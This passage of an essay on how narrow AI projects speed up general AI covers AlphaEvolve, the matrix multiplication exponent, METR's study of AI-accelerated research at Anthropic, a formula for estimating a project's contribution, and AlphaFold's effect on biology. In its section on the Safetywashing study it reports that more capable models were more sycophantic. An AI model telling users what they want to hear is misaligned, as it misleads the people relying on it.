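|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication kernel used in Gemini | 23% faster, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention code for transformer models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| An arithmetic circuit for a future TPU | Removed unnecessary parts |

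A kernel is a small, heavily used program that runs on the chip. Speeding this one up by 23% cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, or slightly less than a day in a three-month run, because the kernel accounts for only about 5% of that time. The reduction in labour may have been more important, since Google DeepMind reported that optimising a kernel had taken experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments.

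AlphaEvolve has since spread beyond these first uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, described its algorithms as deployed across critical parts of Google's infrastructure, and Google Cloud offers the agent to other companies. Digital Today reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of large transformer models, and that Schrödinger, which makes drug discovery software, used it to speed up molecular simulation models about fourfold. The two customers illustrate how the same tool can serve both general AI and chemistry. Their speedups aren't comparable with the 1% saving on Gemini, because doubling the speed of code that nobody had optimised much is easier.

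AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it isn't narrow AI in the sense of the previous section. Many of its jobs are narrow, though, and someone who looked only at how it rearranged one multiplication kernel could easily miss that this work made a general model cheaper to train.

### Matrix multiplication in theory and practice

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, so a faster method would seem to speed up all of AI. The schoolbook method needs eight multiplications for a pair of two-by-two matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. Programmers can treat a large matrix as a two-by-two table of smaller matrices and apply Strassen's method at every level. Doubling the number of rows and columns then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the work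 grows roughly as n^2.81, because log₂7 is about 2.81, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach.

In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for such tricks into a single-player game and trained AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, to play it. For four-by-four matrices, applying Strassen's trick twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve, a much more flexible program, later beat the specialized AlphaTensor on complex numbers, which include all the ordinary ones, with a method that takes 48. Applying a 48-multiplication method at every level lowers the power from 2.81 to 2.79.

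Theorists already had matrix multiplication methods with far lower exponents, but none were practical to run. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, lists two successive upper bounds on the exponent, 2.371339 and 2.371177, which first differ in the fourth decimal place. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applied Google's agent to this painstaking work.

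OpenAI's models then made much larger improvements. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, dates an upper bound on the exponent below 2.258 to late September and a bound of 9/4, or 2.25, to 2 October. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. The proof is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, anyone could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than another theorem allows. OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in Lean.

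Rafael Pass rebuilt the upper bound with more elementary tools, which makes it easier to see where 9/4 comes from. Pass encodes several polynomials together so that c multiplications yield c + 2 useful products, at the price of making the polynomials longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/c. Repeating this step in many variables makes it possible to reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

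The expression is about 2.367 for c = 10, already lower than the bounds from before September, and about 2.261 for c = 100. When c is large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so their ratio is nearly 3/2 and the whole expression approaches 9/4. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, also re-proved the bound and showed that these ingredients can't give a lower one.

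The 9/4 method is useless in practice because of a constant factor that Pass describes as enormous, calling the algorithm "galactic". If only the powers of n mattered, the method would cut the work of multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows from a trillion operations to a billion. OpenAI's October argument didn't construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the mathematics that OpenAI released that month, notes that the argument gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

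More modest methods have begun to help. *FalconGEMM* (2026) presents software that runs Strassen-like algorithms up to 17.85% faster than standard libraries, and up to 55.61% faster than earlier implementations of such algorithms, including AlphaTensor's. According to the paper, commercial deep learning had not used these algorithms until then because the implementations were inefficient. OpenAI's lower bound leaves plenty of room for further gains. For square matrices with 10,000 rows, the bound is half a billion multiplications, 2,000 times fewer than the schoolbook method uses.

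A project's subject is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes to general AI. The 9/4 theorem concerns the central operation of every neural network but hasn't made any of them faster. AlphaEvolve's kernel only divides a multiplication into more convenient pieces, which is of little interest to mathematicians, but it shortened Gemini's training.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

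The broadest measurement of direct automation is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's research. The team had access to scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and about 15 interviews. The report omits most of the evidence that the team considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

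METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on an index of many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

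METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the tentative share as about 80%. If that figure is right, AI use alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

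The estimate depends a good deal on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods of analysis, and 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Someone who saw only the lowest figure would conclude that very little had changed.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews. They don't necessarily contradict METR's estimate, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken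 them without AI.

Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, calculates from this that each researcher's effective output more than doubled. The calculation assumes that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI agents write longer programs than people do for the same task, the true gain is smaller.

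The redactions make all this harder to check, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish also reported reaching many of the same conclusions as METR. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

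The AI that made Anthropic's researchers twice as fast in METR's study was general-purpose, not a specialised tool such as a protein predictor or weather model. But the finding is also relevant to work that looks specialised. Making a language model better at programming improves it in only one field, but programming is a large part of AI research, so the improvement helps to build the next general model. Fine-tuning a model for chemistry mostly doesn't have that effect.

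### Which routes have the best evidence

The evidence that narrow work feeds into general AI is strongest for reused methods, because researchers publish their designs and anyone can compare the 2017 transformer with later language models. The evidence for hardware is the next strongest. General models run on TPUs and graphics chips, but narrow AI was only one of several reasons for making those chips.

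Direct automation is third. METR's study comes closest to measuring an effect on the pace of general AI, but it covers only one company and only general-purpose models. The evidence for narrow programs is weaker, and AlphaChip's benefits are still disputed. Training data and test environments rank fourth. ImageNet is a convincing case, but companies now reveal little about what they train on. Money and talent come last. Investments and job moves are public, but hardly anyone can show what the same investors and people would have done otherwise.

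This order reflects the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect. If METR is roughly right, automation may already matter more than any single borrowed method.

The histories also suffer from a selection effect. People remember the famous spillovers and forget the projects that led nowhere, which makes specialised research look more likely to feed into general AI than it is. The conference that published the transformer paper in 2017 accepted nearly 700 papers. Another of them, from Hinton's group, introduced capsule networks, a new design for recognising images that attracted great interest but has had almost no influence on today's general models. Somebody choosing which papers to worry about in 2017 would have had to pick the transformer paper from among them.

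A smaller bias runs in the other direction. Histories mention designs with names, but a minor improvement to a chip or a code library can help thousands of projects without anyone recording where it came from. A fairer test would be to trace what became of a random sample of specialised projects from one year, including forgotten ones.

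## Estimating how much a project contributes to general AI

A project's counterfactual contribution can conveniently be measured in time, as how much sooner general-purpose AI would reach a chosen level with the project than without it. The level might be matching human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If AI would reach it in June 2031 without the project and in May 2031 with it, the project contributes a month. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the month is an estimate, averaged over the many ways events might unfold.

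The estimate depends on the level of capability being considered. For example, a training method might help models become competent programmers quickly but contribute almost nothing to AGI, because it stops helping long before models reach that level.

### Three inputs for each route

A project can contribute by any of the five routes described in the previous section. Each route needs three numbers:

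- p, the chance that something from the project reaches general-purpose AI by this route
- s, the size of the gain if it does, in days, assuming that nobody else would ever have supplied it
- u, the share of this gain that would not have happened anyway

Multiplying the three gives the route's expected contribution. The project's contribution is the sum over all the routes:

Contribution = Σ (p × s × u)

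The share u is easy to overestimate. Suppose a team discovers a trick worth 100 days of ordinary progress, and rivals would have discovered it a year later. If AI reaches the chosen level within that year, all 100 days count and u is 1. If AI takes five years, the rivals would have had the trick for four of them, and models would be about equally good by then with or without the team's discovery. The only lasting difference would be what people built on the trick during the one-year head start, so u might be 0.1 or less.

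The size s can be negative, for example when a protein project hires engineers who would otherwise have worked on Gemini. The routes can also overlap. If a training method improves a model and the improved model then speeds up AI research, the estimator should count the gain from faster research under direct automation and not under methods.

### A protein predictor and a training method

Suppose one team builds a new protein structure predictor, and a second team at a large AI company publishes a new method for training language models to reason. The inputs in this table are illustrative guesses, written in the order p × s × u.

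| Route | Protein predictor | Reasoning method |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 5% × 30 days × 50% = 0.75 | 60% × 120 days × 20% = 14.4 |
| Hardware and software | 10% × 5 days × 20% = 0.1 | 20% × 10 days × 20% = 0.4 |
| Money and talent | 50% × 5 days × 20% = 0.5 | 50% × 20 days × 20% = 2 |
| Training data and test environments | 1% × 10 days × 50% = 0.05 | 50% × 20 days × 30% = 3 |
| Direct automation | 1% × 20 days × 50% = 0.1 | 40% × 60 days × 20% = 4.8 |
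| Total | 1.5 days | 24.6 days |

The predictor gets only 5% for methods because no leading general model is known to use the techniques invented for AlphaFold. Its share is higher than the reasoning method's because few others would have had a reason to invent the same thing, whereas several AI companies are looking for better ways to train reasoning.

The reasoning method's estimated contribution to general AI is 16 times the predictor's. Most of the difference comes from the methods row, where its figure is 19 times as large. The biggest factor in that row is the chance of spillover, which is 12 times as high. The size is four times as large, while the share is two-fifths as large.

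The 20% share adds more uncertainty to the reasoning method's own total than the 60% chance does. The chance can't be far too low, because it can't exceed 100%, but the share could easily be 2% or 80%. Changing only the share from 2% to 80% moves the total from about 12 days to about 68. Someone with a week to improve the estimate would do best to find out how close rival companies were to the same idea.

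### Turning benchmark scores into time

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can help to estimate the size of a gain. A single benchmark is a poor ruler because most soon become too easy, and models from different years have often taken different ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by fitting 179 models and 38 benchmarks to one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

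score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts every C, D and α until the predicted scores match 1,324 real scores as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still share a scale, because other models took both of their tests. Adding the same amount to every C and D wouldn't change the predictions, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one common-sense test to zero.

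On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year. Ho and colleagues then separated better algorithms from bigger computers. By algorithmic progress they mean a fall in the amount of computation that developers need to train a model of a given capability. They assumed that

C = k log F + b

F is the number of operations in the training run, k measures how much capability rises as F grows, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168. The models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. One LLaMA family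 gave an estimate of 4 and another gave 20.

These figures give a rough way to convert savings in computation into time. A method that halves the computation needed raises capability by 0.168 × log 2, or about 0.12, which is two and a half months of progress at 0.55 a year. At the same rate, the 120 days in the worked example are equivalent to cutting the computation to about a third. A method that saves 5% of the computation adds less than a week of progress.

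Small experiments can give a wrong estimate of how much compute a method saves. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs, or even make them worse, but help more as the runs grow. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A university group that tests a new method on a few graphics cards may therefore badly underestimate it.

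Speeding up one part of AI research speeds up overall progress by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the work.

### Pretraining loss and reasoning models

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes comparing developers by perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. After a model's initial training on a large body of text, called pretraining, perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI has now reached losses below 0.8. The company has used essentially the same measure for years, while benchmarks became too easy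 and dropped out of use.

Anyone who relied on pretraining loss would have missed the rise of reasoning models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports the figures behind his argument in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is related to Ho and colleagues' scale but rescaled. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower, and so better, loss of 0.876 but scores only 137.

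GPT-4o is an ordinary language model, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models. The research group Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 therefore equals a little over a year of progress at the faster pace, or more than two and a half years at the slower one. The gap reflects everything OpenAI changed between the two models, including much more computing power, so it is better treated as an upper limit on what any single method contributed to o1. A later refinement of reasoning training probably contributes far less.

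The timing doesn't fit perfectly either. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that progress became 1.95 times as fast from the same month, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Reasoning training probably explains much of the speed-up, but its exact share is unknown.

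### Correlation with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked on a neighbouring problem. They suspected that many benchmarks for AI safety really measure general capability, which would let a company present a more capable model as a safer one. Their test has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, common sense and medical exam questions. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have the same average and spread.
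2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 71% of the variation. Each model's weighted total is its capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by a safety benchmark, and calculate how well the two rankings agree. The result is 100% for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −100% for opposite ones.

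Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had an 82% correlation with general capability, and scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had an 81% correlation. For comparison, two ordinary capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average. The correlation for a sycophancy test was −67%, meaning that more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues also found that plausible verbal arguments were a bad guide to which benchmarks would correlate with capability, which is a reason to doubt any sorting of projects by intuition alone.

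The same calculation works for scientific benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has a 78% correlation with general capability. Building a better general model may therefore be the most reliable way to raise a GPQA score, so a science project that adopts GPQA as its target can easily turn into capabilities research.

Correlations don't show whether the effect also runs the other way, with training on science making a model better at everything else. They also can't be used for AlphaFold, which can't take a written test. A more serious limitation, which Ho's scale shares, is that the scores measure models rather than methods. When a method spreads without its original model, that model's score is almost no guide to the method's importance. The first transformer, a 2017 translation program, would have done terribly on a general test, but most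 of the models that Ho and colleagues ranked use its design.

### Whether training on one subject improves others

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained language model, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. In imitation training, a larger model wrote solutions and the copy learned to reproduce the correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the copy attempted the problems and earned a reward when its final answer was right. The table gives some of the results in per cent. The imitation results are from the run whose example solutions included long reasoning.

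| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points and the science score by 15. Imitation helped almost as much with science but made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared more than 20 published reasoning models. Imitation changed the models' internal representations and choice of words more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why it did more damage.

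Some of these gains may be smaller than they look. A model fresh from pretraining sometimes loses marks because it doesn't give its answer in the form the test requires. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a small model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, with a program to check each one. The model's score on MATH-500, a general mathematics test, rose from 13% to 65%. On GSM8K, where the original model already gave its answers in the right form, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 83% to 88%, and imitation alone left it at 82%. The five-point gain on GSM8K is better evidence of improved reasoning than the 52-point gain on MATH-500.

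Other experiments suggest that the subject of the training matters less than one might expect, at least for mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training a small model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, with one subject per run. Each run raised the model's MATH-500 score by about 20 points, though mathematics helped most and puzzles least. Science scores rose somewhat after training on other subjects, while logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless the model trained on logic or puzzles. The model had probably learned a good deal of mathematics in pretraining, and almost any reinforcement learning helped it use what it knew.

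*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides similar evidence. A model trained on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring its replies, became nearly as good at mathematics and code as one trained on mathematics with checkable answers. Training with an automatic checker helped much less with open-ended requests. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found a similar imbalance between mathematics and code when training a model to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics made the model better at choosing code, but training on code did little for mathematics. The researchers attribute some of the difference to noisy feedback, since a program with a bug can still pass a limited set of tests.

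Most of these experiments used small models from a single family, Qwen3. Leading models have already had a lot of reinforcement learning and may gain less from more of it. There is also little evidence about training on a single science. GPQA mixes three sciences, so it can't isolate the effect of training on chemistry. The training of Ether0, the chemistry model mentioned earlier, also included reinforcement learning, yet it did worse than the original model on nearly every task, so the method doesn't guarantee wider benefits.

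Still, a project that trains a language model only on mathematics has a good chance of making it better at programming and science, so a narrow subject alone doesn't justify a low p.

### When most progress comes from methods

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of models' capabilities in recent years. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said on the same day that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and not just more computing power, though he added that computing power was still an important foundation for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some of the most capable models in the world.

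Independent estimates are consistent with this but give it weaker support. Ho and colleagues calculate that better algorithms alone, with no increase in computation, would have raised capability by about 0.3 a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), slightly more than half of the total growth of 0.55. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. Such training also uses a lot of computing power, so the progress didn't come from better ideas alone.

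If Kaplan is right, published methods deserve more attention than they would if chips drove most progress. Any number of companies can use a published method at once, unlike a chip. A method that halves the computation needed for training has roughly the same effect as doubling the chips of every company that adopts it. A project that publishes its method can therefore have a much larger s in the formula than one that builds an equally good model but keeps its method secret.

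ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some idea of how much such spreading helps. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' work. Besides reading papers and blog posts, Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, adopt efficiency gains that others have already proved, and learn of ideas through gossip or spying. Knowing that an approach has worked for someone else is useful even without the details.

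Companies also act as if the details matter, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* credits Claude Mythos Preview with more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research but didn't disclose the methods, so outsiders can tell that something had a very large s but not which project it was.

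### Capabilities externalities and the critical path

Some people use simpler rules instead of estimating days. In 2022 the machine learning researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika warned about capabilities externalities, which are general capability gains that safety research produces as a side effect. They advised safety researchers to choose work that makes AI safer than it would otherwise become, and to avoid work that improves safety mainly by making AI more capable. Both later worked with Ren on the correlation test, which researchers can use to check their own benchmarks.

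The advice also applies to scientific projects. If two projects would do equal good for medicine, someone who fears AGI should prefer the one with the smaller side effect on general capabilities. The advice doesn't settle how much extra benefit would justify a larger side effect.

Members of online forums about AI safety often ask whether work is on the critical path to AGI. The phrase comes from project management, where it means the longest chain of dependent tasks. If the foundations and walls of a house take eight months and the kitchen cupboards take two, getting the cupboards sooner won't let the owners move in earlier. On this view, most doctoral research in machine learning adds little to AGI because the next few general improvements will make it obsolete. For example, before the GPT models, many researchers tuned small neural networks for single language tasks that general models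 now do better.

Nobody has a plan for building AGI that shows which work is on the critical path. Developers can reach the same level of capability with more chips, better data or different algorithms, and whichever is scarcest can change from year to year. A method for generating training data might matter little while good text is plentiful and become critical once that text runs out. It is therefore safer to treat being on the critical path as a matter of probability, as p and u already do.

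People on these forums also disagree about whether one person's choice matters. One participant guessed that AGI would arrive at about the same time if a single bright doctoral student left the field, and that progress would slow by only 5–10% if a fifth of all capabilities researchers left. Another replied that one person's expected effect on safety is also tiny, so the student should compare the two effects rather than ignore one. The reply is right, because a small harm still matters when the benefit is just as small.

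MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, agrees that some areas of AI research contribute far more to AGI than others. It valued one more typical trainee working on safety as highly as five to ten more typical capabilities researchers, partly because it considered most capabilities work, such as image generation, pointless. The ratio is a rough judgement, and the example is debatable because image recognition may have looked just as remote from AGI when AlexNet appeared. But the underlying claim is plausible, and it implies that counting AI researchers or papers is a bad way to measure progress towards AGI.

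### Which rankings survive bad guesses

Every input in the worked example could be wrong by a large factor, so it is reasonable to call the totals guesswork. Some errors would not change which total is larger, though. Overestimating every spillover tenfold, for example, would make both totals ten times too high.

Errors that affect only one project matter more, but with a sixteenfold gap they would have to be large to reverse the ranking. If p, s and u for the reasoning method were all two and a half times too high on every route, its true total would be 24.6 divided by 15.6, or about 1.6 days, which is still just above the predictor's 1.5.

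Both totals will usually be wrong, in different directions and by different amounts. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each total has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of five of the truth. There is then an 89% chance that the reasoning method really does contribute more. If that two-in-three chance is instead for being within a factor of ten, the figure is still 80%. But if two projects have estimates of 10 and 20 days, factor-of-five errors leave only a 62% chance that their order is right. The formula can therefore be used to separate a protein predictor from a promising reasoning method, but seldom to rank two reasoning methods.

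Rare breakthroughs could change even the clear rankings. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a handful of changes, above all the transformer, made language models far more efficient. If the protein predictor had a 0.5% chance of producing a breakthrough like the transformer, worth 1,000 days with a share of 50%, that chance would add 2.5 days and more than double the predictor's total.

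That chance is probably too high. The transformer paper was one of nearly 700 at its conference, which suggests a chance of about 0.14% per paper, or an allowance of 0.7 days. Even this is generous, given the selection effect described earlier. The reasoning method could also contain a breakthrough, so adding the allowance to both totals narrows the gap from sixteenfold to about elevenfold.

A campaigner choosing between two targets needs only a ranking. Someone deciding whether better protein structures are worth bringing AGI 1.5 days closer needs the absolute number, which could be wrong by a factor of ten. They can redo the comparison with 0.15 days and with 15 days. If better protein structures seem worth it in both cases, a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision.

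## Scientific and social value, and the harm narrow systems can do

Whether better protein structures are worth bringing AGI 1.5 days closer also depends on how much good the structures do. A project's social value is the benefit it brings beyond what would have happened anyway, minus any extra harm it causes.

Rivals can reduce this benefit, as they can a project's contribution to general AI. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. That same month, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published a rival program, RoseTTAFold. It was less accurate, and its developers had borrowed ideas from DeepMind's public account of AlphaFold 2, so biologists might not have had good predictions in 2021 without DeepMind. They would probably have had them within some years, though, so AlphaFold's social value lies in providing them sooner.

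### Four levels of evidence

Evidence that a project does good comes at four levels, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- **Benchmark win**: the system beats other methods on a standard test.
- **Use**: scientists, forecasters or doctors work with it.
- **Changed result**: they discover or decide something that they otherwise wouldn't have.
- **Measured gain to people**: somebody lives longer, eats better or avoids a loss, and a fair comparison traces the gain to the system.

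A system can reach one level and never reach the next. It may do well on a test that doesn't resemble real work, people may try it because it is fashionable, or it may make a discovery that never helps anyone. The levels measure the strength of the evidence for a system's value, not the value itself. Basic research can take decades to reach patients, so the early evidence for a project may be weak even if it later brings large benefits.

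| Project | Highest level with good evidence | Not yet demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Changed result | A medicine that depended on it |
| AI weather forecasting | Changed result | Lives or incomes saved by the AI forecasts themselves |
| AI in Swedish breast screening | Changed result, in a large randomised trial | Fewer deaths from breast cancer |
| Rentosertib, a lung drug | Measured gain to people, but only in a small trial | The same gain in a large trial |
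| GNoME, a crystal predictor | Benchmark win | That many of its crystals are both new and useful |

### AlphaFold's effect on biology

Every two years, organisers of a protein prediction contest score entries out of 100 and treat 90 as equal to a laboratory measurement. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. Researchers soon began using the predictions because they are free. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used the database of predictions.

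It is harder to say how much their research changed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million papers, patents and protein structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted laboratory-measured structures at a rate 45–49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. But productive researchers may adopt new tools sooner, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't establish strict causal links. Google DeepMind supported the study, which Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* describes as an independent assessment.

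Hill and Stein looked instead at total output and found that biologists measured structures at almost the same rate after July 2021 as before. The two findings are compatible if the most eager users of AlphaFold were already unusually productive, or if other biologists measured fewer structures.

AlphaFold changed how biologists measure protein structures. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. For proteins without a close relative, just under half of projects used a starting structure before AlphaFold's release, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterward. By early 2024, more than half of the projects in this group that used a starting structure took it from AlphaFold.

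Hill and Stein also compared proteins that had a measured structure before AlphaFold with proteins that had none. Basic research on the second group grew by 15–40% relative to the first. In one case, biologists studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish used AlphaFold's structure for an obscure protein called Tmem81. They guessed that it joins two other sperm proteins to recognise the egg, and their experiments supported the guess. But the 15–40% is relative, so some of it may be attention that moved from well-studied proteins to neglected ones.

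Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, are less optimistic about exploration. They estimate that AlphaFold raised the number of measured structures by 41% for proteins it predicts confidently along their whole length. The increase came from further work on proteins already measured. First measurements did not rise, and a larger share of them were of proteins similar to known ones. The two studies may both be right, because Hill and Stein counted papers on what proteins do and left out papers reporting new structures. A biologist can study a neglected protein from its predicted shape without measuring it. Mohnen and Gans worry that future AI systems will then have less varied measurements to learn from.

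There is little evidence of gains to patients. Hassabis and colleagues report that research linked to AlphaFold 2 is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Their source, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, found this for individual papers but found no significant effect when comparing researchers or laboratories. Hassabis and colleagues also claim that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research aims at understanding disease, but that figure depends on how disease research is defined. Using standard medical subject headings, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson counted 9.4% of the papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly, and 14.8% of those linked to it indirectly, as disease research.

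Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins, though their data were noisy and mostly missed companies' unpublished work. One explanation is that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to develop a drug that works. According to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, most drugs that fail in trials bind to the protein they were designed for, but it is the wrong protein for the disease. Isomorphic Labs, AlphaFold's drug-discovery offshoot, had not yet tested a medicine in people when it raised $5 billion in November 2026.

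### Weather forecasts for hurricanes and farms

Traditional weather models solve equations for the movement and heat of the air. AI models learn from past weather how the atmosphere tends to develop. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI model beside its physics model in February 2025, and ECMWF (2025) estimated that each forecast needed about a thousandth of the usual energy. The AI model's errors are now 5–15% lower for most variables up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. But the AI model tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones and works on a coarser grid, so ECMWF still considers the physics model indispensable for fine detail.

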